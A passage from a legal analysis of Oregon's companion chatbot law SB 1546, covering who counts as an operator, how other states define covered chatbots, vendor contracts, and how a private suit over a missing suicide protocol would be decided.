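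The developer of the model has a better defense, because a companion is a "system", of which the model is only one component, and the developer didn't write Wren's instructions or schedule its check-ins. A plaintiff would argue that the developer has control because it supplies the model that produces Wren's messages and may be able to cut off the vendor or forbid certain uses. But being able to withdraw the model isn't the same as controlling the finished product. The introduced bill's digest, a plain-language summary, did refer to "those who make AI software", but the printed bill stated that the digest was not part of it.

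Washington's legislators considered covering developers expressly. *House Bill 2225* (2026), as introduced, defined an operator as anyone who "makes available, develops, or controls access to" a companion. It also exempted underlying general-purpose models unless someone offered, configured or deployed them as companions, or they behaved like companions. A substitute bill kept "develops", but the next version removed it, and the law as passed has neither that word nor the exemption.

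Another state's drafts show that people writing a very similar law thought "develops" would add something to making a companion available or controlling access to it. Oregon's definition has never included the word, though another state's drafts can't determine what Oregon's words mean. If the developer offers a companion directly to the public, it is still an operator of that product, for the same reason as the wellness business.

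The app store is the hardest case. In ordinary speech, an app store makes apps available. It could also remove Wren, and the act says an operator may not "allow" users access to a companion without a protocol. Read literally, those words support a decent argument that the store is an operator.

The duties suggest that an app store isn't an operator. A store normally can't read what subscribers write to Wren, so it can't detect suicidal messages or make Wren respond to them. Few people would call Wren "the operator's" companion if the operator were the store. California's age-signal law treats app stores and app developers separately. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) says the law requires a person who "owns, maintains, or controls" an app to request age data from an operating system provider or app store. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that stores must pass the user's age bracket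 to app developers. An Oregon court could sensibly draw the same line between a store and the companies behind an app, but the phrase "makes available" leaves real doubt.

The cloud company is less likely to be an operator, though its servers come close to the literal definition of a platform. They combine hardware and software, and Wren could not run or answer users without them. But the company makes the servers available to the vendor, while the vendor and the wellness business decide what users receive. The change from "operates" to "controls" also helps the cloud company. A plaintiff might plausibly argue that a host helps operate the software on its machines, but it's much harder to argue that the host controls Wren's behavior. If the cloud company sold and managed a ready-made companion with memory and check-ins, it would be in the vendor's position.

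### Users who create characters and publishers of open-weight models

Character.AI lets users create characters as well as talk with them, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) quotes earlier reporting that users have made millions of bots there, some imitating girlfriends, parents or therapists. An individual is a "person", and the act has no minimum size or revenue for an operator. A teenager who publishes a boyfriend character might therefore seem to need a suicide protocol and a yearly report.

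The teenager's best argument is that the company supplied the companion. Her backstory and instructions for the character do nothing until the company's software adds a model, a memory and perhaps notifications. She also can't see other people's conversations or make the software detect anything in them. The legislature was worried about children using chatbots, so it would be odd if it had imposed clinical duties on a child for writing a fictional boyfriend. A court could avoid that result by treating the company's software, with the character loaded, as the "system" that someone must control or make available to count as an operator.

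That answer is weaker for a business that publishes a character to attract customers, links it to its own database and decides when it will send messages, because the business has then taken over some of the powers that make a company an operator. The host is an operator either way because it controls the platform. According to NPR, Character.AI settled several lawsuits in January 2026 over alleged harm to teenagers, including one with the family of Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

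The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable equipment can download and run them. A general-purpose model released this way is usually only a component. The publisher doesn't control the companions that strangers build from it and may not know they exist. If the publisher trained the model to act like a girlfriend, it is harder to say that the model is only a component, but the weights alone don't include a lasting memory or a way to send check-ins.

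Suppose instead that the publisher releases a complete package, with the model, a memory and a friendly character that messages the user every evening. Anyone in Oregon can install it, so the publisher has probably made a companion available there, even if the package is free. The publisher could build crisis detection and a link to the 988 line into the software, but it couldn't easily count referrals on other people's computers unless the software sent the figures back.

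A woman in Bend who installs the package and runs it to keep herself company controls a companion and is also a user in Oregon. Read literally, the definition would make her an operator and require her to write a suicide protocol for herself. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, because every duty in the act assumes that an operator is protecting someone else. If she let her friends use the companion through a website, she would be much closer to an ordinary operator.

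### When a companion has several operators

The act does not limit a companion to one operator. The definition covers "a person" who does certain things, and more than one person can do them at once. The act also does not name a lead operator or divide the duties between a vendor and its customer, so if both companies behind Wren are operators, each has all the duties.

For some duties, one company's work should be enough for both. A single notice on Wren's chat screen informs the user no matter which company put it there. The vendor and the wellness business can also use the same suicide protocol, provided that each "has" it. But an operator must publish the details on "the operator's website", so a page on the vendor's site wouldn't satisfy the wellness business's duty. The annual report can go on any "publicly accessible" website.

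The vendor and the wellness business can also both count the same referral. Each operator's report must state how many times "the operator provided a referral", and when Wren gives a subscriber the 988 number, both companies can say that they provided it. If both count it, the total across the published reports will be too high. The act has no rule against double counting, and no agency has the power to make one.

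The special rules for minors apply when an operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, and two operators of the same companion may know different things. The wellness business might have a date of birth showing that a subscriber is a minor, while the vendor sees only an account number. The business then has the extra duties, and the vendor may not. If the business sends the birth date to the vendor so that Wren can behave appropriately, the vendor has those duties too. A vendor might therefore prefer not to receive the birth date, but the business can't protect the child properly unless the vendor acts on it or gives the business settings to do so.

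### What a licensee can do and what it needs from its vendor

A licensee such as the wellness business has duties that partly concern software it didn't write. The table applies if the business controls its branded app and website and the vendor controls how Wren converses.

| Duty | What the licensee can do itself | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that output is artificial | Place the notice in its app | Nothing, unless the vendor supplies the chat screen |
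| Suicide and self-harm protocol | Adopt a protocol, consult clinicians and publish the details | Detection, a block on encouragement, referrals inside the conversation and further intervention |
| Identifying minors | Check its own account records | Any signs of age in the conversations |
| Disclosures and break reminders for minors | Decide on the wording and which accounts receive them | A way to make Wren itself deliver them |
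| Limits on romance, guilt and rewards for minors | Remove rewards that it added to the app | Changes to Wren's instructions and tests of the results |
| Annual report | Publish it | A count of referrals to the licensee's own users |

The entry on reminders reflects a small difference in wording. The general notice must appear on the platform, but for minors the operator must "cause" the companion to make the disclosures. So a banner that the wellness business adds to its app may satisfy the general notice requirement but not the requirement for minors.

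The protocol depends most heavily on the vendor. The licensee can write the policy, but the vendor has to make the software recognize a suicidal message. Baker Botts points out that software doing this in real time will miss some cases and raise false alarms in others. A contract can't remove those errors, but it can require the vendor to show the evidence behind its method, test it at agreed intervals and report the results. The vendor can also be required to give warning before any update that changes Wren's memory, check-ins or responses to a crisis.

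The contract should entitle the licensee to a count for reporting that separates its subscribers from those of the vendor's other customers. The public report needs only totals. The licensee may still want access to some conversation records to check whether the referrals worked, and that access would need its own privacy terms.

Companies should draft these terms from the enrolled act, because some published advice still reflects the introduced bill. Baker Botts recommends checking whether vendor agreements cover "mandatory conversation interruption", and Orrick also refers to interruptions and annual filings. A licensee that followed this advice could pay for an interruption feature it doesn't need and leave out the further intervention it does need for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

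Both firms also advise companies to review indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. An indemnity from the vendor could repay the wellness business after a lawsuit. It doesn't stop an injured subscriber from suing the business, because she never agreed to the arrangement. It's worth little if the vendor has no money or the contract caps the payment at a year's license fees. Baker Botts suggests checking insurance for the same gap.

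A contract also can't change who is an operator. A wellness business that sells Wren in Oregon remains an operator even if its contract names the vendor as the "sole operator", and a vendor that keeps control of the software remains one even if the contract names the business instead. If the vendor refuses to build a suicide protocol and the business can't add its own, the business must withdraw Wren from Oregon, even if the vendor has promised to pay for any harm.

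Contract terms may still be evidence of control. If a vendor reserves the right to approve every change to Wren, a plaintiff can use that term to help show that the vendor is an operator. The same reasoning could discourage a model developer from imposing detailed safety conditions on its customers, for fear that a court would treat those conditions as control. That would be a poor result, and it is another reason to distinguish a developer's general rules from decisions about how a particular companion behaves.

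### How other states define an operator

The neighboring laws use different verbs in their definitions, which matters most for vendors. The table applies each definition to a vendor that runs a companion under another company's brand, assuming the product is a companion under that law.

| Law | Who is an operator | Whether the vendor is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon SB 1546 | A person that controls a companion or platform, or makes one available | Probably, because it controls the companion |
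| New York | A person or business that "operates for or provides" a companion to a user | Probably, because it operates the companion for users |
| California SB 243 | A person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user | Doubtful if only the licensee deals with users |
| Washington HB 2225 | A person or entity that makes a companion available or "controls access to" it | Probably, if it can admit users or shut them out |

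California's definition is the narrowest for a vendor with no direct customers among the public. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22601*, a company is an operator only if it makes a platform available to a user, and control alone isn't enough. The vendor might still be covered if a court decided that it and its customer made the platform available together. Gluck's comparison suggests that "control" may "slightly expand" the Oregon and Washington definitions, which could determine whether such a vendor has any duties under those laws.

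An app store is more likely to count as an operator under the Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) than under Oregon's law, because a store controls access to the apps it distributes. Washington's law also uses the word "entity", which fits a public university better than any term in ORS 174.100 does. Earlier versions of the Washington bill excluded educational entities from the definition of an operator, but the final law doesn't.

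New York's definition of an operator includes any "member, affiliate, subsidiary or beneficial owner" of a business, and ends with a requirement to operate or provide a companion (New York State Senate, *Section 1700*, 2025). If everyone on the list must meet that requirement, listing them adds little, because an affiliate that provides a companion is usually a business in its own right. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the requirement applies only to the business, and that its owners count even if they don't provide the companion themselves. In Oregon, she would have to show that an owner controls the companion or its platform, or makes one available.

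Washington and New York both limit "users" to people who use a companion for personal purposes, and both exclude operators and their agents. Oregon has no such limit, so employees whose employer gives them a companion may well be users.

California's later child-safety statute, Adam's Law, which GovBuddy reproduces as SB 1119, doesn't treat an entity as an operator when it makes a companion available exclusively to its own personnel for use in workplace settings. Colleges have a similar exemption for chatbots they provide exclusively for use in educational settings. These exemptions apply only to that law, and most of its new duties begin in July 2027. Oregon's act excludes certain kinds of software and devices but no kind of operator, so a college or employer there has to rely on what its software does to fall outside the act.

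## How other states' definitions treat the same products

A journaling bot that never asks its users a question falls outside Oregon's law, even if they confide in it. California and Washington would very likely cover it, because their definitions depend on what a chatbot can do. Colorado would probably cover it too, along with many chatbots that people wouldn't think of as friends.

Tobey and colleagues count twelve states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine, including Oregon's, take effect in 2027. A company that offers one chatbot nationally therefore has to apply several different tests to it.

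### What a chatbot is able to do

The definition in the California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires a natural language interface, which lets people type or speak in ordinary words, and "adaptive, human-like responses". The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing anthropomorphic (human-seeming) features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Washington's definition is very similar but leaves out social needs.

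The California and Washington definitions don't require a system to ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, or require that anyone designed it to be a friend. Those are the two hardest things to prove about an ordinary assistant in Oregon. Removing a romance app's check-ins might take it outside Oregon's law but would make no difference in California or Washington, because the app can still sustain a relationship. A homework helper that turns into a confidant is also a much easier case in those two states, because a plaintiff wouldn't have to show that its maker planned the friendship.

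Mayer Brown contrasts the two states' focus on natural language with Oregon's focus on behavior. The language requirement probably matters less than this contrast suggests, since a system can hardly ask questions or keep up a dialog, as described in Oregon's definition, without using language.

It is less clear how much ability is enough. A large language model can play a romantic partner for anyone who asks, unless its maker trains or instructs it to refuse. If that ability counts, nearly every chatbot built on such a model could meet California's definition, and a bank's customer service chatbot would fall outside it only because of the exclusions. A narrower reading would count only what the product can do as offered, with its actual memory, instructions and limits. That seems more sensible, because the definition refers to a "system", not to everything the underlying model could do in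 another product.

Even the narrower reading probably covers ChatGPT, which remembers its users and can talk warmly about their lives. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, warned that California's definition was broad enough to affect assistants with seemingly innocuous purposes. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims similarly says that purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers a chatbot outside the exemptions. Gluck thinks both states' definitions may cover tutors and assistants even if companionship isn't their main function.

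The maker's best argument is that remembering a user isn't the same as having a relationship with them. A pharmacy's computer stores customers' prescriptions, but few customers would say it meets their social needs. Gluck's chart lists no definition of "relationship" in either law, so a court would have to decide how close the relationship must be. The maker of a chatbot with no memory between conversations has a stronger defense, although a plaintiff could argue that "multiple interactions" includes several messages in one long conversation.

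On a natural reading, the reference to social needs makes California's definition narrower than Washington's, because it adds a condition that Washington's law doesn't have. Gluck suggests that it may make the definition wider, which works better if "including by" introduces only examples. A chatbot could then count in California by meeting a lonely person's social needs in a single evening, even if it couldn't sustain a relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists human-seeming features as an element of the definition, which fits the narrower reading better. The two readings give the same answer for a product with both memory and a warm manner.

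The workplace and college exemptions in Adam's Law, California's newer child-safety statute, don't take a product out of SB 243.

### Washington's limit to personal use

Washington counts people as users only if they interact with a chatbot "for personal use", which Gluck notes may exclude business and workplace uses. The limit is in the definition of a user, not of a chatbot, so an operator could have duties to only some of the people who use the same product.

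Suppose an engineer uses an assistant to check code at work and to talk about her divorce at home. She is a user at home but probably not at work. Her employer's contract with the vendor can't fully settle whether she is a user, because the definition depends on how she interacts with the chatbot. If she discusses the divorce with the office version at lunch, that is arguably personal use too. The vendor could reply that her employer supplied the tool for work and that one conversation doesn't change its purpose.

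Oregon's law can be wider than Washington's because it has no personal-use limit. If an employer gives night-shift workers an AI companion to keep them company, with memory, personal conversation and unprompted questions about loneliness, the vendor can argue in Washington that the workers aren't users. In Oregon, the vendor would have to argue that relieving loneliness on the night shift is part of "business operations".

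### Laws that cover most public chatbots

Colorado's definition covers an artificial intelligence system that the general public can access and that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official summary of the act that Governor Jared Polis signed on 29 May. The definition doesn't mention relationships, but it does require the system's communications, whether text, images or sound, to be "adaptive", which would probably exclude a recorded telephone menu.

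Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the same group. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, also describe Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as having the broadest approach, which doesn't depend on a companionship design or a lasting relationship, but they don't include Connecticut. Because the two accounts agree about the other four states, a company can plan for general coverage there with more confidence than in Connecticut.

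The maker of a general-purpose chatbot would have a weak argument in Colorado that the word "primarily" takes its product outside the definition. It could say that people use the product mainly to write, code and look things up, and converse with it only to give instructions. But the version that passed the House, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), separately excluded chatbots designed mainly for researchers, for shopping and for commercial use by businesses. Few of those exclusions would be necessary if a practical purpose already took a chatbot outside the definition. The consumer version of ChatGPT also holds a conversation in the ordinary sense, whatever the topic.

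Colorado's House text had a broader exclusion for retailers than Oregon's SB 1546. It excluded software "primarily designed" for commerce, including product recommendations and customer support, while Oregon excludes only software that operates "solely" for a listed purpose. A shopping bot that spends ten minutes comforting a grieving customer may therefore still qualify for the Colorado exclusion.

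A math tutor is harder to classify. The House text excluded narrowly tailored educational tools in school settings, unless their designers meant them to simulate emotional companionship. A tutor that parents buy for use at home doesn't fit that exclusion easily. It might fit another exclusion, for software designed for a narrow topic, but only if it can't produce sexually explicit output or maintain a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. Giving a distressed student a crisis number once probably doesn't count as maintaining a dialogue.

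Colorado's attorney general may clarify some of this. On 11 August the office filed proposed rules for the chatbot law and another AI statute, with comments open until at least 26 October. *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office's page on the process, singles out the contents of the annual report as needing clarification but doesn't mention which chatbots the law covers. A company should still check the definitions in the adopted rules.

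### Exemptions for a chatbot inside another service

*Six states, one playbook*, published by the news site Transformer in March 2026, compares bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. It reports that all except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, and that this could benefit companies such as Meta and Google. A company with a popular website or app could put its chatbot there and avoid duties that a stand-alone competitor would have.

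The bills that Transformer calls "structurally similar" to Oregon's resemble it more in their duties than in their definitions. Colorado's bill never used Oregon's three behaviors. Colorado legislators introduced it on 19 February, before the Oregon House amended SB 1546, so it can't have copied Oregon's finished law.

The exemption in the introduced version of Colorado's bill was ambiguous. It excluded a feature within another application, web interface or program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". If those words describe the larger application, a social network could claim the exemption for its chatbot, because the network itself isn't a conversational service. If they describe the feature, the exemption excludes only features that the bill didn't cover anyway. Transformer's account assumes the first reading, which gives the exemption some effect.

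The Colorado House removed the exemption by 20 April, and a Senate committee restored a narrower one on 5 May. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), the feature must not be "designed to simulate emotional companionship" or to encourage emotional dependence, and it can't be part of a social media platform. Those conditions would stop a social network from using the exemption for its assistant and anyone from using it for a girlfriend character.

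Google might still benefit. The *Google Search* assessment by Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, describes an "Ask Anything" box that Google added to its AI-written search summaries in May 2026. The box leads into AI Mode, where users can continue in a conversation. Common Sense Media objects that everyone under 18 gets the same search experience, with no age gate for the AI features.

AI Mode is a feature within another service and isn't part of a social network. But the committee's amendment also requires that the feature not be a conversational AI service, and a plaintiff or regulator could argue that AI Mode is one. Google could reply that AI Mode primarily searches the web, or that this condition describes the surrounding service, as it arguably did in the first draft. The second reply is weaker under the amendment, because the same phrase now excludes "a feature of a social media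 platform", which seems to describe the chatbot rather than its host.

The full Senate adopted four more amendments three days after the committee vote. The summary of the signed act includes the committee's new definition of an operator, which suggests that the rest of the committee's amendment survived, but a company relying on the exemption should use the wording of the signed act.

Arizona wasn't among the twelve states with a law by September. Hawaii's bill became law, but according to Tobey and colleagues, it is the only one of the twelve laws without exceptions for business or other narrow uses, so the exemption was probably removed. Idaho enacted its bill, which legislators had amended in March. Nebraska's original bill seemed likely to die in committee, and the state passed a chatbot law through another bill, LB 525. The March drafts aren't enough to show that a company can use the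 exemption in Idaho or Nebraska.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, according to Transformer, and a Google representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on 18 March. The company didn't answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in writing them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google is "consistent on what they want to see" when it works with lawmakers on particular provisions. NPR made a stronger claim in a September headline, *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*.

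Critics thought the bills would do little for children. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance said they would be "cementing the status quo" while letting legislators feel they had fixed the problem. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project accused technology lobbyists of supplying whole bills and then using proxy groups to create the impression of local support. The similar wording in several states suggests coordination, as Transformer says, but doesn't show who wrote the exemption. Transformer also doesn't list Colorado's bill among those Google publicly supported.

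Family and youth groups disagreed over Colorado's bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) records that Mothers Against Media Addiction, the National Parents Union and Cynthia Montoya testified against it on 5 May. The Colorado PTA and the state's Boys & Girls Clubs supported it. The record doesn't give their reasons, so it's unclear how many opponents objected to the exemption. After the signing, Healthier Colorado celebrated the result in *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), but Murray reported in *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* that some advocates thought the final bill was too weak.

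Colorado's first draft included an exemption that could exclude a character because it is part of a larger product. Oregon has no such exemption, so Ani, the girlfriend character inside Grok, is not excluded there on that ground. A state that adopted Colorado's exemption could therefore fail to cover a character like Ani, even if its definition were much broader than Oregon's.

### Five products in five states

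The table assumes that all five products are available to the public. The romance app has the three behaviors. The general-purpose chatbot and the chatbot inside a social network both have memory but no companion character or emotional check-ins. Parents buy the tutoring bot to teach math at home, and it remembers the student's progress. The retailer's bot remembers sizes and orders and deals only with shopping. The Colorado entries use the House text with the Senate committee's changes.

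| Product | Oregon | New York | California | Washington | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose chatbot | Doubtful, probably not. It may lack unprompted emotional questions and a relationship design. | Doubtful. Follow-up questions count more easily, but the design requirement remains. | Doubtful, probably yes. It can sustain a relationship and arguably meet social needs. | Doubtful, probably yes for personal use. | Yes, unless a court reads "primarily" very narrowly. |
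| Tutoring bot | No, while it only teaches. | Doubtful, probably not. It would need emotional questions and a simulated relationship. | Doubtful. There is no education exclusion, but it may not meet social needs. | Doubtful. The education exclusion requires a school or instructional setting. | Doubtful. The exclusion for narrow topics may apply. |
| Retailer's bot with memory | No | No | No, if its use is only customer service. | Doubtful, probably not. Memory alone shouldn't defeat the exclusion. | No |
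| Chatbot inside a social network | Doubtful, probably not, for the same reasons as the general-purpose chatbot. | Doubtful | Doubtful, probably yes | Doubtful, probably yes for personal use | Probably yes. The exemption for embedded features leaves out social media. |

Several answers depend on details that a company can change. If the tutor starts asking about a student's friendships every evening, its status in Oregon becomes doubtful, and it becomes more likely to count as a companion in California and Washington. If the social network adds a boyfriend character with check-ins, that character is a companion in all five states. The retailer's bot is at most risk in Washington, where it could lose its exclusion if it both keeps up a relationship and provokes emotional responses. A message about a lost wedding dress might provoke strong emotion, but a court would probably require more than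 a customer's annoyance with a delivery.

### What a company serving all five states would have to assume

For a romance app, the safe assumption is that all of these laws apply. For a general-purpose chatbot, the safe assumption is that Colorado's law applies and that California's and Washington's probably do. The chatbot's maker would therefore need AI disclosures and a suicide protocol even if it was sure that Oregon's definition didn't cover its product.

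Extending that protocol to Oregon would add fairly little work, because Colorado's House text already required referrals, a count of those referrals, and a procedure for repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon adds a clinical standard for any further intervention. A company could follow those rules as a precaution while maintaining that its assistant isn't a companion.

Colorado requires operators to use reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. A company that runs the same age checks nationwide will have "reason to believe" that some of its Oregon users are minors, which is enough to trigger Oregon's extra duties toward minors if the product is a companion. The company could then no longer argue that it didn't know its Oregon users' ages.

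A tutoring company should assume that at least one of the five state laws covers it, unless it sells only to schools and limits the product to lessons. A retailer can reasonably assume that none of the five laws covers it if its bot handles only shopping, but it should check that the bot still fits Washington's exclusion whenever a vendor adds memory or a warmer personality.

Oregon's definition is narrower, but Oregon may not be the easiest state for every product. The companion for night-shift workers may have no "users" in Washington or New York, and Colorado's law covers only systems that the general public can access. If that companion has all three behaviors and no exclusion applies, Oregon may be the state where its vendor most clearly has duties.

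## How a dispute over coverage would be decided

SB 1546 leaves enforcement to injured individuals, so a judge will first apply its definitions when an injured person sues. Suppose a woman in Salem pays $15 a month for a self-help app. Its chatbot remembers her, discusses her life at length and ends many replies by asking how she feels. The Nevada company that runs the app considers it a coaching tool and therefore has no suicide protocol. In 2027 she mentions suicide in three conversations, is never referred to the 988 line, and injures herself, leaving her with a $4,000 hospital bill.

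### Who can sue, and over what injury

Section 2 of the Oregon Legislature's enrolled act lets "an individual" sue, not only a user. If the woman were 16 and her father paid the bill, he could argue that the loss was his and sue in his own name.

The plaintiff needs an "ascertainable loss of money or property or other injury in fact". The first part of that phrase also appears in the Unlawful Trade Practices Act, Oregon's main consumer protection law, and Oregon courts have read it broadly. In *Scott v. Western International Surplus Sales* (1973), the Oregon Supreme Court allowed a claim over a tent that lacked features the seller had described, although the buyer hadn't proved how much less the tent was worth. In *Clark v. Eddie Bauer* (2023), it held that a shopper who buys clothes because of a false discount can have lost money even if the clothes were worth the price.

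In *Paul v. Providence Health System* (2012), patients paid for credit monitoring after a thief stole their records. The court held that money spent to guard against a possible future loss was not an ascertainable loss.

The hospital bill easily qualifies if the missing protocol caused the injury. The $15 fee is harder, and it matters because every subscriber paid it, including those who were never in danger. A subscriber could argue that the law barred the company from giving her access, so she paid only because of the violation. The company would answer that she received the coaching she paid for and that the missing protocol never affected her. *Clark* helps her a little, but the shopper in that case had relied on a false statement, and a missing protocol is not a false statement.

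"Other injury in fact" extends the right to sue beyond financial loss. The act doesn't define the phrase, but federal courts use "injury in fact" to decide who may sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court required a concrete harm and held that people could not sue over credit files that wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists but were never sent to a lender. Oregon courts don't have to follow that decision, but if they did, a physical injury would count and serious distress probably would too. A user whose only complaint was that the operator hadn't posted its annual report would be unable to sue.

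Private suits under the Unlawful Trade Practices Act require a willful violation, but section 2 of SB 1546 has no such requirement. The Nevada company's honest belief that its chatbot wasn't a companion is therefore no defense to the claim about the protocol, and the company can still owe damages.

### From the complaint to the evidence

In an Oregon state court, the complaint must state the facts that make up the claim. This plaintiff must allege facts showing that the chatbot simulated a relationship through all three behaviors, that the company controlled it or made it available in Oregon, and that the company's violation injured her. A complaint that calls the app "an AI companion" and describes only its memory should fail.

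The company would probably respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge would assume that the facts in the complaint were true and decide whether they supported a legal claim. If the complaint quoted only questions that followed up on something the woman had just written, the judge could decide whether such questions were "unprompted" without hearing evidence. If they weren't, the case would end there, unless she could amend the complaint to add questions that were.

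Disputes about what the app was built to do usually can't end so early, because the evidence is in the company's files. The plaintiff could ask for the instructions given to the model, the code that schedules messages, and any tests of whether emotional questions kept subscribers paying. Her chat history would show what the app did. Both sides would need to preserve the version she used, since an update might have changed its behavior before she sued.

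The company could then ask for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. Such a motion is easier to defeat under Oregon's rules than under federal rules. If a point requires expert opinion, the plaintiff's lawyer can generally defeat the motion by swearing in good faith that a qualified expert is ready to testify, without naming the expert or describing the testimony. Whether a memory and a set of instructions amount to a simulated friendship could well require expert opinion.

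A company from another state can usually move a suit from state to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake. The federal judge would have to predict how Oregon's courts would read the definitions, or could ask the Oregon Supreme Court, which is how *Clark* reached that court. Many apps also require customers to use arbitration, and SB 1546 doesn't forbid such terms. An arbitrator's decision about what counts as a companion would bind only the parties and might never become public.

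### Who must prove an exclusion

The company might also claim that its app operates solely for "education" or "productivity". SB 1546 doesn't state who must prove an exclusion. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Allocation of the burden of persuasion* (2013) sets the general rule that each party must prove the facts the law makes essential to its own claim or defense, so the plaintiff must prove the simulated relationship and the three behaviors. It is less clear whether she must also prove that no exclusion applies.

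The company can argue that she must, because the exclusions are part of the definition, so software that operates solely for education isn't a companion. It can also point to other provisions in the Oregon Revised Statutes that assign the burden expressly. *Oregon § 646.555* (2026), on telephone sales, puts it on the person claiming an exemption. *Burden of proof* (2025), in the state's securities law, does the same and adds that a complaint needn't rule out the exemptions. The legislature could easily have copied either provision into SB 1546.

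The plaintiff would answer that those provisions only confirm the usual rule, under which a party that relies on an exception must prove it. The US Supreme Court applied that rule to an exemption in age discrimination law in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008). SB 1546 also puts the exclusions in a separate subparagraph from the test. If she had to disprove the exclusions, she would need to show, mostly from records the company holds, that the software didn't operate solely for any of the nine listed kinds of purpose.

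The plaintiff has the better argument, though no Oregon court has applied either side's argument to this act. The burden of proof would affect the outcome only if the evidence were evenly balanced, for instance if half the company's documents described the app as a course and half as a friend. A careful plaintiff would still include facts in the complaint to show that the likely exclusions don't apply.

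A plaintiff who wants only $1,000 might sue in a small claims department, where the evidence code doesn't apply, according to the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Evidence Code*. The first decisions on what counts as a companion could therefore be brief, informal rulings that no other judge has to follow.

### What counts as one violation

A plaintiff who wins recovers her actual damages or $1,000 "for each violation", whichever is greater. The act doesn't define a violation. Troutman Pepper Locke asks whether a violation occurs each time a person uses a deficient companion, or even several times in one conversation. The table applies four ways of counting violations to the woman in Salem, who used the app on 60 days and sent 12 messages about suicide in three conversations. Her actual damages are the $4,000 hospital bill.

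| What counts as one violation | Violations | Statutory damages | What she recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having no protocol | 1 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Each conversation in which she mentioned suicide | 3 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Each message about suicide that received no referral | 12 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Each day of access without a protocol | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The first count fits the duty best, because the act requires the operator to *have* a protocol and doesn't directly require a referral after every message. For the same reason, an operator with a sound protocol might not violate the act every time its software misses a message. The count by days has some support too, since the act forbids an operator to "allow" access without a protocol, and the company allowed it 60 times. But the plaintiff's injury must result from the violation, and on most of those days the missing protocol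 did her no harm.

Violations of other duties are easier to count. If the operator knows that a user is 13 and lets him talk for ten hours without a break reminder, it has missed the reminders due after three, six and nine hours. That looks like three violations, although the user would still have to show that the missing reminders injured him.

A court is unlikely to limit every plaintiff to $1,000, because the words "for each violation" must have some effect. The Unlawful Trade Practices Act, by contrast, gives a private plaintiff actual damages or $200, with no mention of each violation. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the fixed sums in Oregon and California to encourage more suits than Washington's law, which sets no fixed sum.

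An operator that owed $60,000 to each of 10,000 injured subscribers would owe $600 million. It could contest that total by citing *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), an Oregon case about automated phone calls. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a very large total of statutory damages can violate the Constitution even if the amount for each violation is lawful. The court sent a $925 million award back for review.

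For many operators, the injunction and the legal fees will matter more than the $1,000 in damages. An order to stop offering the app without a protocol would in practice protect every user in Oregon. The act lets the court award fees only to a plaintiff who wins, so a company that proves its chatbot isn't a companion can't recover its own fees under section 2.

### Vagueness and free speech

The Nevada company could argue that the definition is too vague to enforce, because nobody can tell in advance what an "emotional topic" is. Due process requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it covers. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court applied that rule less strictly to business regulation with civil penalties and more strictly where a law threatens free speech.

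A vagueness challenge to the whole definition would probably fail, because its meaning is clear enough when applied to an app that sells a virtual girlfriend who messages users to ask whether they are lonely. The company has a better argument that the definition is vague as applied to its own app, which is a much closer case. That argument is also more sympathetic because the law has no willfulness requirement. A judge would normally try to interpret an unclear phrase before striking it down, so a vagueness argument is more likely to narrow the definition than to defeat it. The concern about vagueness supports judging "emotional topics" by subject rather than by each user's feelings.

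The free speech argument is more serious. The definition depends partly on what a chatbot talks about, and the rules for minors restrict particular statements, such as expressions of romantic interest. Courts are usually most suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. But courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that it did, and the parties settled before an appeals court could decide.

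Oregon would reply that the subject matter only identifies the product. An operator may let its companion talk to adults about grief, provided the operator has a protocol. The required notice is also a fact about the product, and courts give states more room to require factual disclosures from businesses. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, a trial judge refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision.

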